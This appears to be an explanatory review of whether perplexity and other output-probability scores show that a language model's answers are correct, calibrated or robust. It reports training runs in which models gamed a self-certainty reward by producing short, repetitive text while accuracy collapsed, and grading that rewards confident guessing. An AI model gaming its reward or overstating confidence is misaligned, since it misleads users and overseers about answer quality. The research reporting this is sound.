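# Does low perplexity mean a language model's output is correct or robust, and what do internal measures add?

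## What perplexity measures, and what counts as correct and robust

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one and adds it to the text. Perplexity summarizes the probabilities the model gave to a passage's tokens in one number, which is lower when those probabilities are higher.

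Researchers have long used perplexity to compare language models. Measuring it for a model's own answers takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the probabilities as it generates the text. Many people therefore read low perplexity as a sign that an answer is right, or that the model would repeat the answer if the user rephrased the question. Researchers disagree about how far this reading holds, partly over the evidence and partly because papers use "perplexity" for several quantities and "reliable" for several properties that don't always occur together.

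### From hidden state to probabilities

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a vector for each token position, called a hidden state. The next token depends directly on the last layer's hidden state at the latest position, written h below. The model also stores one vector for every token i in its vocabulary, the output embedding wᵢ. Multiplying the two gives that token's raw score, or logit:

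zᵢ = wᵢ · h

In the small Pythia models that Nicolini, Staiano and colleagues (2024), in *The Garden of Forking Paths*, examined, h holds between 128 and 2,048 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,304 entries, so a fairly short vector fans out into a very long list of scores. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the list into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

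Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator of softmax and cancels. Softmax therefore keeps the differences between logits and discards only their common level. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Confidence* that this normalisation can mask how resilient the underlying hidden state h is. But a vocabulary has far more tokens than h has dimensions, so the full list of probabilities, together with the output embeddings, usually determines nearly everything in h. Most of the information is lost afterwards, when someone keeps only the top probability or an average.

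### Describing one prediction

The simplest measure of a single step is the log-probability of the chosen token, log pᵢ (natural logarithms throughout). It is 0 for a token with probability 1, −0.01 for probability 0.99 and −1.20 for probability 0.30. Other measures use more of the distribution. The table gives their formulas and applies them to two invented predictions. In prediction A, three tokens have probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. In prediction B, one token has probability 0.50 and fifty others have 0.01 each. The subscripts 1 and 2 mark the most likely and second most likely tokens.

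| Measure | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 probability | p₁ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top-2 probability, summed | p₁ + p₂ | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Top token's share of the top 2 | p₁ / (p₁ + p₂) | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Logit margin | z₁ − z₂ = log(p₁ / p₂) | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| Entropy | −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ | 0.74 | 2.65 |
| Effective vocabulary | 1 / Σ pᵢ² | 2.0 | 3.9 |

By entropy and effective vocabulary, A is the more confident prediction, since nearly all its probability is on two tokens. By logit margin, B is much more confident, because its top token is fifty times as likely as any other, while a tiny change in the logits would swap the top two tokens in A. Which measure to use depends on the question. The margin helps show whether the top choice would survive a small disturbance, and entropy helps show how many continuations are plausible. The margin is the logarithm of the ratio of the top two output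 probabilities, so anyone who can see those probabilities can compute it without access to the model's internals.

Users of commercial models often see only part of the distribution. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) calculated entropy from only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, the most that commercial interfaces expose. When they recomputed the scores for one model, Phi-3.5-mini, from the full vocabulary, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before.

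### From tokens to a passage

The probability of a whole answer y, given a prompt x, is the product of its token probabilities. That product shrinks with every added token, so long answers look unlikely merely for being long. Perplexity removes this effect by averaging the log-probabilities over the N tokens before undoing the logarithm:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

Perplexity is also the geometric mean of the tokens' inverse probabilities. Its minimum is 1, which occurs when every token in the passage has probability 1. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, interpret larger values as an average "branch factor", so a perplexity of 4 corresponds to a choice among four equally likely tokens at each step.

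Some papers, including *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) and *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025), leave out the exponential and still call the result perplexity. This does not affect how answers are ranked, because the exponential never changes which of two values is larger. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro accordingly report identical results for perplexity, average negative log-probability and the geometric mean of token probabilities. The omission does matter when reading absolute values. The logarithmic version can be as low as 0, while perplexity itself is never below 1, so a reported "perplexity" below 1 must be a logarithm.

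### Three uses of one word

The choice of text makes a larger difference. Output perplexity is based on the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it generated, while reference perplexity is based on the probabilities it would have assigned to a given correct text. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, with probability 0.95, and gives Canberra 0.04, each name being one token. The mistake shows up only in the reference perplexity, which is 1/0.04, or 25. The output perplexity is 1/0.95, or about 1.05.

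In a third use, a model scores text that a person or another system wrote and that may be wrong. Serrano and colleagues recall that for many years researchers thought language models were useful only for estimating fluency, and built them into translation systems to make the output read more naturally. A fluent sentence can still be false. In their example, a sentence giving the year the Second Continental Congress signed the Declaration of Independence is as fluent with 1501 as with 1776, and a model needs some knowledge of history to prefer 1776. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this kind of scoring to test such knowledge with BrainBench, a set of paired abstracts, one original and one altered. It counts the abstract with the lower perplexity as the model's choice.

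The claim that an answer is probably right because the model was confident is about output perplexity, and testing it requires answers that somebody has marked right or wrong. The claim that one model is better than another is usually about reference perplexity. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about the second kind of claim, though its title could suggest the first. It defines perplexity on ground-truth data and objects that the measure mixes confidence with correctness, so a less accurate model with better-calibrated confidence can rank above a more accurate one. Applying this result to a model's own answers requires a further argument.

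The meaning of perplexity can change even within one paper. In their local analysis, Liu and colleagues define it as the negative log-probability of the token the model predicted. In their comparison of ways to choose prompts, the "perplexity-guided" method minimises the negative log-probability of the target answer, a reference quantity. A prompt can have low perplexity by the first definition and high perplexity by the second, as in the Sydney and Canberra example.

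### Correct, calibrated, able to rank, robust

Correctness is a property of a single answer, and it has to be checked against something outside the model. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro had a separate language model compare each final answer with the benchmark's solution, and its verdicts matched human judgment in 99% of the 1,000 cases they audited. For program code, unit tests can check correctness.

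A score is calibrated if, over many answers, its confidence matches how often the answers are right. For example, about 70% of the answers it assigns 70% confidence should be right. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size, so that zero is perfect.

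A score can also be judged by how well it ranks correct answers above wrong ones across many answers, regardless of its absolute level. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer gets a better score than a randomly drawn wrong one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For output perplexity, where lower counts as better, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro measured an AUROC of 0.87 with Qwen-3 4B on the mathematics benchmark MATH, but 0.33 with GPT-OSS 20B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. An AUROC of 0.33 means that the wrong answers usually had lower perplexity than the correct ones.

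Whether an answer is robust depends on which changes are permitted. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) uses the standard adversarial definition, under which a prediction is robust if no input within a small distance ε of the original changes it, whether or not the prediction is correct. The changes may be to the prompt, such as a paraphrase, a new layout or a different order of examples. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which example order alone moved accuracy between 54% and 93%. The changes may also be to the internal computation, such as a slight shift in the hidden state. A paraphrase shifts the hidden state too, but in particular directions and sometimes by a lot, so an answer that withstands small arbitrary shifts may still change when the prompt is paraphrased.

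We also need a rule for when two answers count as the same, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes semantic entropy, which deals with a related problem by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing, and computing entropy over the groups.

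Any of the four properties can hold while the other three fail:

- A model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, gives each answer a confidence of 0.50, and changes most of its answers when the user rewords the questions. It is mostly correct and nothing else.
- A model gives every answer a confidence of 0.30, and 30 of 100 are right. The score is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and most of the answers are wrong. Rewording may change them all.
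- A model gives its 10 right answers 0.99 and its 90 wrong answers 0.98. The AUROC is 1, while average confidence exceeds accuracy by 88 percentage points. These answers, too, may change with the wording.
- A model replies "Paris" to every question, always with a confidence of 0.99. It is as robust as a model can be.

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 uncertainty scores on Qwen3-1.7B's short answers to TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Perplexity had the third-best AUROC, 0.71, but the second-worst ECE, 0.74. Ecc, a score that compares several sampled answers with one another, had the lowest ECE, 0.41, but its AUROC was 0.37, worse than chance. Perplexity's ECE depends on how it is converted into a confidence between 0 and 1. A different conversion could lower the ECE considerably, but it would not change the AUROC if it kept the answers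 in the same order.

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro found a case of calibration without ranking. They trained a classifier to estimate, from the probabilities, the chance that each answer was right, then averaged the estimates to predict accuracy on a whole benchmark. The averages were often close even where the classifier could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, because its errors cancelled out. Such averages could still show a company which kinds of question its model handles badly, but the individual estimates would not reliably tell a user whether a particular answer is right.

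### Ten tokens, one of them wrong

Suppose a model gives a ten-token answer in which nine tokens are routine phrasing, each with probability 0.99, and the tenth is a wrong name with probability 0.30. The negative log-probabilities add up to 9 × 0.01 + 1.20, or about 1.29. Their average is 0.129, and the exponential of that gives a perplexity of 1.14. A correct ten-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.85 has a higher perplexity of 1/0.85, or about 1.18.

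| | False answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 1.14 | 1.18 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.30 | 0.85 |

The false answer has the lower perplexity and the higher probability as a whole. The one token that decides whether the answer is true counts for a tenth of the average, and the nine predictable tokens outweigh it. It would count for even less in a longer answer. With 99 predictable tokens around the same wrong name, perplexity would drop to 1.02.

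The last row of the table suggests judging an answer by its least likely token. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) lists that score alongside perplexity. In Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's results on MATH, using it instead of perplexity raised AUROC from 0.54 to 0.80 for Llama-3 8B but lowered it from 0.62 to 0.37 for Ministral-3 3B. One possible reason for such failures is that a token can be improbable for harmless reasons. If "began" and "started" would serve equally well, neither can have a probability much above one half, even though the facts are not in doubt. More selective scores are designed to separate these cases from real errors. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) describes two: SAR, which weights tokens by their relevance, and Claim Conditioned Probability, which works on one claim at a time and tries alternative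 tokens within it. All of these scores still use output probabilities, so the example counts against the plain average but leaves open how much better another score based on the same probabilities could do.

Researchers hold three different views on how useful output probabilities are. One is that they are a usable sign of correctness. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) cites work supporting this view, in which the likelihood of the answer a model builds by always taking the top token performed very well as a measure of uncertainty. A second view is that probability fails where it matters most, on errors the model makes with confidence. Veličković and colleagues support this view with a proof about reference text. Liu and colleagues hold a third view, that internal measures supply what output probabilities lack. They propose the Token Constraint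 Bound (δ_TCB), which estimates how far the last hidden state can shift before the next-token distribution changes by a set amount.

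## The case for output probability as a sign of correctness

Language models learn by predicting the next token of existing text. The training loss is the negative log-probability the model gave to the token that came next, and a model can lower it by matching its probabilities to frequencies. Suppose that in a large set of cases a model gives one token a probability of 0.70 and the only alternative 0.30, but the first token comes next 60% of the time. The average loss is 0.696. Changing the probabilities to 0.60 and 0.40 lowers it to 0.673, the lowest possible value. Long training should therefore produce roughly calibrated probabilities. A calibrated score that varies between questions must also have an AUROC above 0.5, because answers at 0.90 are right more often than answers at 0.60.

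This argument is weaker where the training text is wrong, because the loss still rewards agreement with it. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) concede in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* that a model can be certain and wrong when its training data repeat the same mistake throughout, but they still regard uncertainty scores as a reliable indicator of errors. Whether they are right depends on how the scores perform in tests.

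### Early tests

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tested T5, BART and GPT-2 and found all three poorly calibrated on question answering. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, got a much better result with models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. They listed the possible answers in the prompt under letters and measured the probability the model gave each letter. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt, but got worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above".

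When a question lists the answer options, the model has only one way to give each answer. In an open question, it may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so neither string's probability alone shows how likely the model is to name him.

For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues tested average loss per token, the logarithm of output perplexity, as a sign of correctness. The models answered by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. On TriviaQA, right answers tended to have lower loss than wrong ones. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the model they examined did badly on all the problems where its loss was high. They averaged the loss because harder programming problems need longer solutions, so a total would partly measure length. They also sampled 200 answers per question and estimated their entropy, on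 the hypothesis that a model's answers vary more when it is guessing. On HumanEval this signal weakened as models grew, because larger models often wrote many different programs that were all correct.

Another of their scores, P(True), uses a second prompt. After the model answers a question, this prompt repeats the question and answer, and the model chooses between "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability it assigns to "(A)". The 52-billion-parameter model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct far more often than its answers overall. Kadavath and colleagues also fine-tuned models to predict, before answering, whether they would answer correctly. When trained only on TriviaQA, the largest of these predictors reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but 0.61 on LAMBADA, a test of filling in a missing word. Adding LAMBADA and two other tasks to the training raised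 the AUROC on LAMBADA to 0.85. Unlike perplexity, this predictor requires training on answers already marked right or wrong.

### Calibration over meanings

Kadavath and colleagues' best results depended on questions that listed the possible answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the argument to open-ended questions by measuring the model's confidence in the meaning of an answer. They sampled 50 answers to each question and mapped those with the same meaning to one short form. They took the share of samples with the most common meaning as the model's confidence, and counted its answer as correct if that meaning was right.

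Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on the training loss. Suppose a model gives its most common meaning a 70% probability on some set of questions, but that meaning is right on only 60% of them. The model could lower its loss by reducing the probability of every string with that meaning on those questions. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. The rest of their explanation is a conjecture with partial proofs. They assume that training has already made every improvement that is easy to learn. An adjustment of this kind should be easy to learn if the model can predict, before it writes the first token, how its own answers will be distributed over meanings, even if it can't predict which meaning is correct.

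The researchers tested the conjecture's predictions in more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models (those with only next-token training) were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated, in contrast to the size trend in Kadavath and colleagues' multiple-choice tests. When base models wrote out their reasoning first, they were poorly calibrated on mathematics. The theory allows for this, because a model often can't predict its final answer before working it out. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples than its accuracy would justify. To test the theory more directly, the researchers trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict each model's own distribution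 of answers on GSM8K. Calibration was better where the add-ons predicted well.

This is the best available explanation of why confidence should track correctness. But it applies to a quantity that takes 50 samples to estimate, and the perplexity of a single answer could behave quite differently.

### One answer against many samples

Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, compared around thirty uncertainty scores using shared software. Their main measure, the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), tracks the average quality of the remaining answers as the most uncertain ones are discarded. It is 1 if the score discards answers in the ideal order and 0 if it does no better than chance. On four question-answering datasets, with base versions of Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, the probability of the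 whole answer was among the five best scores overall. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering school and university subjects, it came first for Stable LM and second for Mistral. On GSM8K it fell well behind the best methods.

Vashurin and colleagues add that many papers leave out this simple score and compare new methods only with entropy-based ones, which often do worse. This can make the new methods look more useful than they are.

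Aichberger and colleagues make a theoretical case for the same score. A measure of uncertainty follows from how forecasts are penalised. The usual logarithmic penalty leads to the entropy over all possible answers, which researchers can only approximate by sampling. A zero-one penalty, which depends only on whether an answer is the model's most likely one, leads to one minus the probability of the most likely answer. Greedy decoding usually finds an answer close to the most likely one, so a single pass is enough to estimate this measure.

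They tested this on three question-answering datasets with six Llama-3.1 and Falcon Mamba models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probability of the greedy answer had an average AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.707 for the best alternative, a form of semantic entropy computed from ten sampled answers. The single-answer score did best in 13 of 18 settings. Its AUROC depended a good deal on how correctness was judged. For short answers, it was between 0.79 and 0.84 when correctness was judged by word overlap with the reference, and between 0.70 and 0.73 when it was judged by another language model.

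More recent comparisons have similar results. *The First Token Knows* (2026) used only the model's confidence at the first token of the answer. Across three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of two trivia datasets, this gave a mean AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement in meaning among several samples and 0.700 for confidence the model stated in words. For machine translation, *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) uses token probability and entropy as baselines because earlier work had found them to be the best training-free methods on its dataset. Comparisons between output probability and stated confidence are less settled. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which one does better can depend on how researchers measure them, even for identical answers.

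Most of this evidence concerns the probability of the whole answer or of selected tokens, rather than perplexity. Aichberger and colleagues advise against dividing the log-probability by length, the step that turns a sequence probability into perplexity. Ou and colleagues tested both measures on one benchmark with the small model Llama-3.2-1B. The AUROCs were similar and not high, at 0.628 for perplexity and 0.618 for sequence probability.

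### Combining the probabilities differently

Defenders attribute many of perplexity's failures to averaging across tokens. In the ten-token example above, scoring only the token that answers the question gives the false answer 0.30 and the correct one 0.85, so the correct answer ranks higher.

Multiple choice is the easiest case because the answer is a single letter. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) describes a raw and a rescaled confidence score. The raw score is the probability of the predicted letter at the first generated token. The rescaled score divides that by the total probability of all the valid letters, which excludes any probability given to line breaks, punctuation or the opening words of an explanation. If A has 0.40, B has 0.10 and tokens that aren't valid letters share the remaining 0.50, the raw confidence in A is 0.40 and the rescaled confidence is 0.80.

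For longer text, someone has to decide which tokens matter. Claim Conditioned Probability tests alternative tokens within a claim. In Vashurin and colleagues' tests on generated biographies, it separated supported from unsupported claims with an AUROC of 0.74 for English text by Mistral 7B, compared with 0.62 for perplexity restricted to the same claims. For Russian text by another model, the scores were 0.67 and 0.48. Better use of the output probabilities clearly helped here, though the scores were still far from perfect.

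After a long chain of reasoning, scoring only the final answer may not help. Once a derivation has reached "so the total is 42", a model will usually give 42 a high probability whether or not the derivation is sound. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) therefore looks for weak points earlier in the text. The method, DeepConf, starts with a confidence value for each token position. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) gives the formula, in which P(j) is the probability of the j-th likeliest token:

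C = −(1/n) Σⱼ log P(j), for j = 1 … n

A high value means high confidence, despite the minus sign. When one token has nearly all the probability, the others have tiny probabilities, and their negative logarithms are large. With n = 3, the value is 3.08 for probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and 1.11 for probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30.

DeepConf then averages C over overlapping groups of tokens (2,048 per group in the original work). It can score a reasoning trace by its least confident group, by the least confident 10% of groups, or by its final portion. The rationale is that a cluster of uncertain tokens such as "wait" and "however" often comes before a mistake, and an average over the whole trace would hide that cluster. Given several traces for one question, the method takes a vote over their answers, either weighting each answer by its trace's confidence or counting only the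 answers from the most confident traces.

*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that the bottom-10% score captures only part of the information about correctness and that its performance changes with the group length. An estimator trained on the sequence of confidence values was less sensitive to choices like this. This partly supports the defenders' reply, because the sequence contains more information than a fixed summary captures.

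DeepConf also uses output probability to choose between several attempts at the same question, which is a harder task than most of the tests above. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) compared four token-certainty scores, each averaged over the whole response, on the AIME mathematics competitions and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The scores were better at ranking questions than at ranking answers to the same question in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and score, and the difference was statistically clear in 34 of them. A good AUROC over a mixed set of questions may therefore be due in large part to the model being less certain on hard questions.

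Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in 2024. A second model groups the sampled answers by meaning, and each group's probability is the sum of its answers' probabilities. The discrete version ignores the probabilities and counts answers. Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers, eight meaning Paris and two meaning Lyon. The entropy over the strings is log 10, or 2.30, which looks like complete uncertainty, but the entropy over the two groups is only 0.50.

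In later results, semantic entropy performs well but does not consistently beat a single probability. In Aichberger and colleagues' experiments, the standard version averaged 0.690, below the 0.721 for the greedy answer's probability. The test may partly explain this. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) notes that the original procedure measures uncertainty on random samples but grades a separate, greedily decoded answer. The paper proposes grading the most confident group of meanings instead, so that the uncertainty and the answer come from the same distribution.

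### Confidence as a training reward

If confident answers are more often right, then training a model to be more confident might make it more accurate, with no need for marked answers. Several groups have tried this with self-certainty, which *Two is better than one* (2026) defines as follows, where U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, pₜ is the model's distribution at step t, and T is the length of the answer:

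self-certainty = (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. Expanding it shows that self-certainty equals DeepConf's token confidence, computed over the whole vocabulary and averaged over the answer, minus a constant.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) tested two ways of using self-certainty. Maximising it directly raised accuracy at first, but the model then collapsed. The paper's own method, Intuitor, uses self-certainty only as a relative weight, and the paper reports that this kept training stable. But in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), all three models trained with Intuitor improved early and then got worse. In two reported runs, with Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on MATH fell to zero.

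*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tracked what changed as several certainty rewards failed, using a run with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, for comparison.

| | Certainty rewards, early in training | Certainty rewards, later | GRPO, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | about 7,300 | 731–1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Entropy | 1.05 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |
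| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 30.6–36.2 | 24.5 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |

The models had learned to produce short, repetitive text because it is easy to predict. *Two is better than one* reports the same behavior, with models producing templates of about 100 tokens when self-certainty was the only reward. To correct this, it adds a second reward for agreement among the final answers of several samples.

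The early gains suggest that among the answers a model ordinarily gives, the more certain ones are somewhat better, so reinforcing them helps. The collapse shows that this relation stops holding when training targets confidence itself, because a model can become more certain without becoming more accurate. Confidence may still be informative in a model that never had such training, but it would be a mistake to check a model's answers with a score it was trained to raise.

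*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* also tested rewards based on different levels of certainty within a response. Feedback from the highest-certainty band led to quick gains followed by a substantial decline, while feedback from the lowest band kept more of the improvement and ended at about 60% validation accuracy. This fits DeepConf's premise that the least certain parts of an answer are more informative, although a training result alone can't establish that.

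### Where the view holds

Answer length has a large effect. Vashurin and colleagues pooled results across their datasets and both base models and computed PRR separately for answers of different lengths. DegMat, in the last column, measures how closely sampled answers agree in meaning.

| Answer length (characters) | Whole-answer probability | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | DegMat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
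| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

For answers of a few characters, scores based on a single answer's probabilities are at least as good as sampling and take much less compute. For answers longer than about 85 characters, perplexity does much worse than sampling. The effects of length and task are hard to separate, since the shortest answers come largely from multiple choice and many of the longer ones from translation, summarisation and worked mathematics. On summarisation, most single-answer scores did no better than chance, and some did worse.

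Aichberger and colleagues' results separate the two better, because their models answered the same questions once in a phrase and once in a full sentence. When a language model marked both sets of answers, the AUROC of the greedy answer's probability fell from 0.70–0.73 for phrases to 0.56–0.65 for full sentences. The AUROC of discrete semantic entropy fell almost as much, from 0.69–0.72 to 0.57–0.63. Variation in wording therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the marking may also be less accurate for full sentences.

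Model size seems to matter less for these scores. In the same tests, the 70-billion-parameter Llama models did no better than the 8-billion ones. P(True) is probably an exception. Vashurin and colleagues found that it was mostly no better than chance with 7- and 12-billion-parameter models, and they suspect that the models were too small. None of these comparisons includes the token probabilities of the largest commercial systems, so the results may not apply to those systems.

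Training stage affects calibration more than ranking. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory covers only models trained to predict text, and later reinforcement learning often makes models overconfident. But in Aichberger and colleagues' tests, output probability ranked short answers nearly as well for instruction-tuned models as for base models, with AUROCs of 0.70–0.72 against 0.72–0.73 when answers were marked the same way. A developer could use such a score to send the least certain answers to a human reviewer, but would need marked examples to learn what error rate a given score implies.

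## The case against: fluent, confident answers that are false

Even with perfect calibration, about 50 of 1,000 answers given a probability of 0.95 each should be wrong, and a user can't tell from the score which ones. The objection to relying on output probability is that real models make more confident errors than this, and that perplexity can be low for reasons unrelated to the facts in a text. Some causes of these problems mainly make calibration worse, while others can make any score computed from a single answer's probabilities misleading.

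### Rare facts and popular falsehoods

Researchers call a plausible but false statement by a language model a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that a calibrated model must produce some hallucinations even if its training text contains no errors. Their argument uses the model to classify statements as true or false. Half of the test statements are true, sampled in proportion to how often they occur in the training text, and the other half are drawn at random from E plausible false statements. A statement is classified as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/E.

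Suppose the judge accepts a share m of the falsehoods. Each of these has a probability above 1/E, so together they make up more than m of what the model writes. Suppose the judge also rejects true statements that make up a share r of the training text. If the model is calibrated, about the same share of its own output lies below the threshold. True statements can fill at most V/E of that share, because there are at most V of them and none has a probability above 1/E. The rest must be false. The judge's error rate is (m + r)/2, which gives:

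model's error rate ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − V/E − δ

Here δ is the calibration gap at the threshold, the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of the training text that lie above it. Ordinary training keeps δ small because a model with a large gap could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities, which is much the same reason Nakkiran and colleagues gave. V/E is small when a question has many possible wrong answers, such as the 364 wrong dates for a birthday.

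Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. For these facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once. They use Alan Turing's estimator, in which the share of items seen once in a sample approximates the probability that the next item will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

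The theorem also subtracts correction terms, the largest of which is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. With a million examples and perfect calibration, a singleton rate of 20% implies an error rate of at least about 8%. With 100 million examples, that minimum rises to about 18%.

The result extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover prompts or replies such as "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of the earlier bound becomes vacuous when the training corpus is large enough, unless one makes a further assumption about the probabilities of facts. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship and found that its coefficients varied a lot with the model's type and capacity and with the data. The theory therefore predicts which facts a model will get wrong better than it predicts the exact error rate.

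But the bound concerns how often a model errs, and errors on rare facts needn't be confident. A calibrated model with no information about a birthday should give every date a probability of about 1/365. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for one author's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Sampling would reveal this uncertainty, as would the date's probability. Perplexity could still be low, as with the wrong name in the ten-token example. If 29 routine tokens with probability 0.99 each surround a one-token date with probability 1/365, the perplexity is only 1.23.

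Popular falsehoods are harder to detect. If 90% of the passages that answer a question repeat the same myth, a model that has learned the text well will give the myth a probability of about 0.90, the same as it would give a truth that 90% of passages state. Kalai and colleagues list such copied errors as a separate cause of hallucination, because their theorem assumes error-free training text. They add that later training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Where it doesn't, defenders of output probability have little to offer, as Aichberger and colleagues concede.

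### Further training makes models more certain

Most people use models that have had post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 plots the model's confidence against its accuracy on multiple-choice questions (Kalai and colleagues reprint the two plots). The base model was well calibrated, but calibration was worse after reinforcement learning.

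A simple example shows why rewards can have this effect. Suppose a question has two options, and option A is right for 60% of questions of that kind. Next-token training favours giving A a probability of 0.60. If the model instead receives a reward of 1 for each correct answer and chooses A with probability q, its average reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is highest when q is 1. Taken to its limit, such training would make the model fully confident in answers that are right 60% of the time and in those that are right 90% of the time, so its confidence would no longer even rank them. Milder sharpening harms calibration but keeps the ranking. For example, squaring the two options' probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 turns 0.70 into 0.84 and 0.90 into 0.99.

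The way researchers grade models also encourages guessing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". Under such grading, a guess always has at least as high an expected score as "I don't know". Suppose a model is asked for someone's birthday and gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.70, one particular date 0.10 and all other dates 0.20 in total. If training removes "I don't know" and scales up the dates in proportion, that date's probability rises to 0.33, although the model has learned nothing about the birthday. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target in the question instead. With a target of 90%, a correct answer would earn one point, a mistake would lose nine, and "I don't know" would score zero, so guessing would raise the expected score only above 90% confidence.

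In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, using the probability of the first token of the answer. About 20% of the base model's wrong answers in their test had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned model's had a probability of at least 0.9. Llama and Gemma models showed similar changes.

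A cutoff chosen on a base model would therefore let through many more errors after post-training, and a probability of 0.9 from an assistant can't be read as a 90% chance of being right. Higher probability can still go with better answers. Aichberger and colleagues found that output probability ranked short answers nearly as well for instruction-tuned models as for base models, and a developer can choose a new cutoff.

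### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

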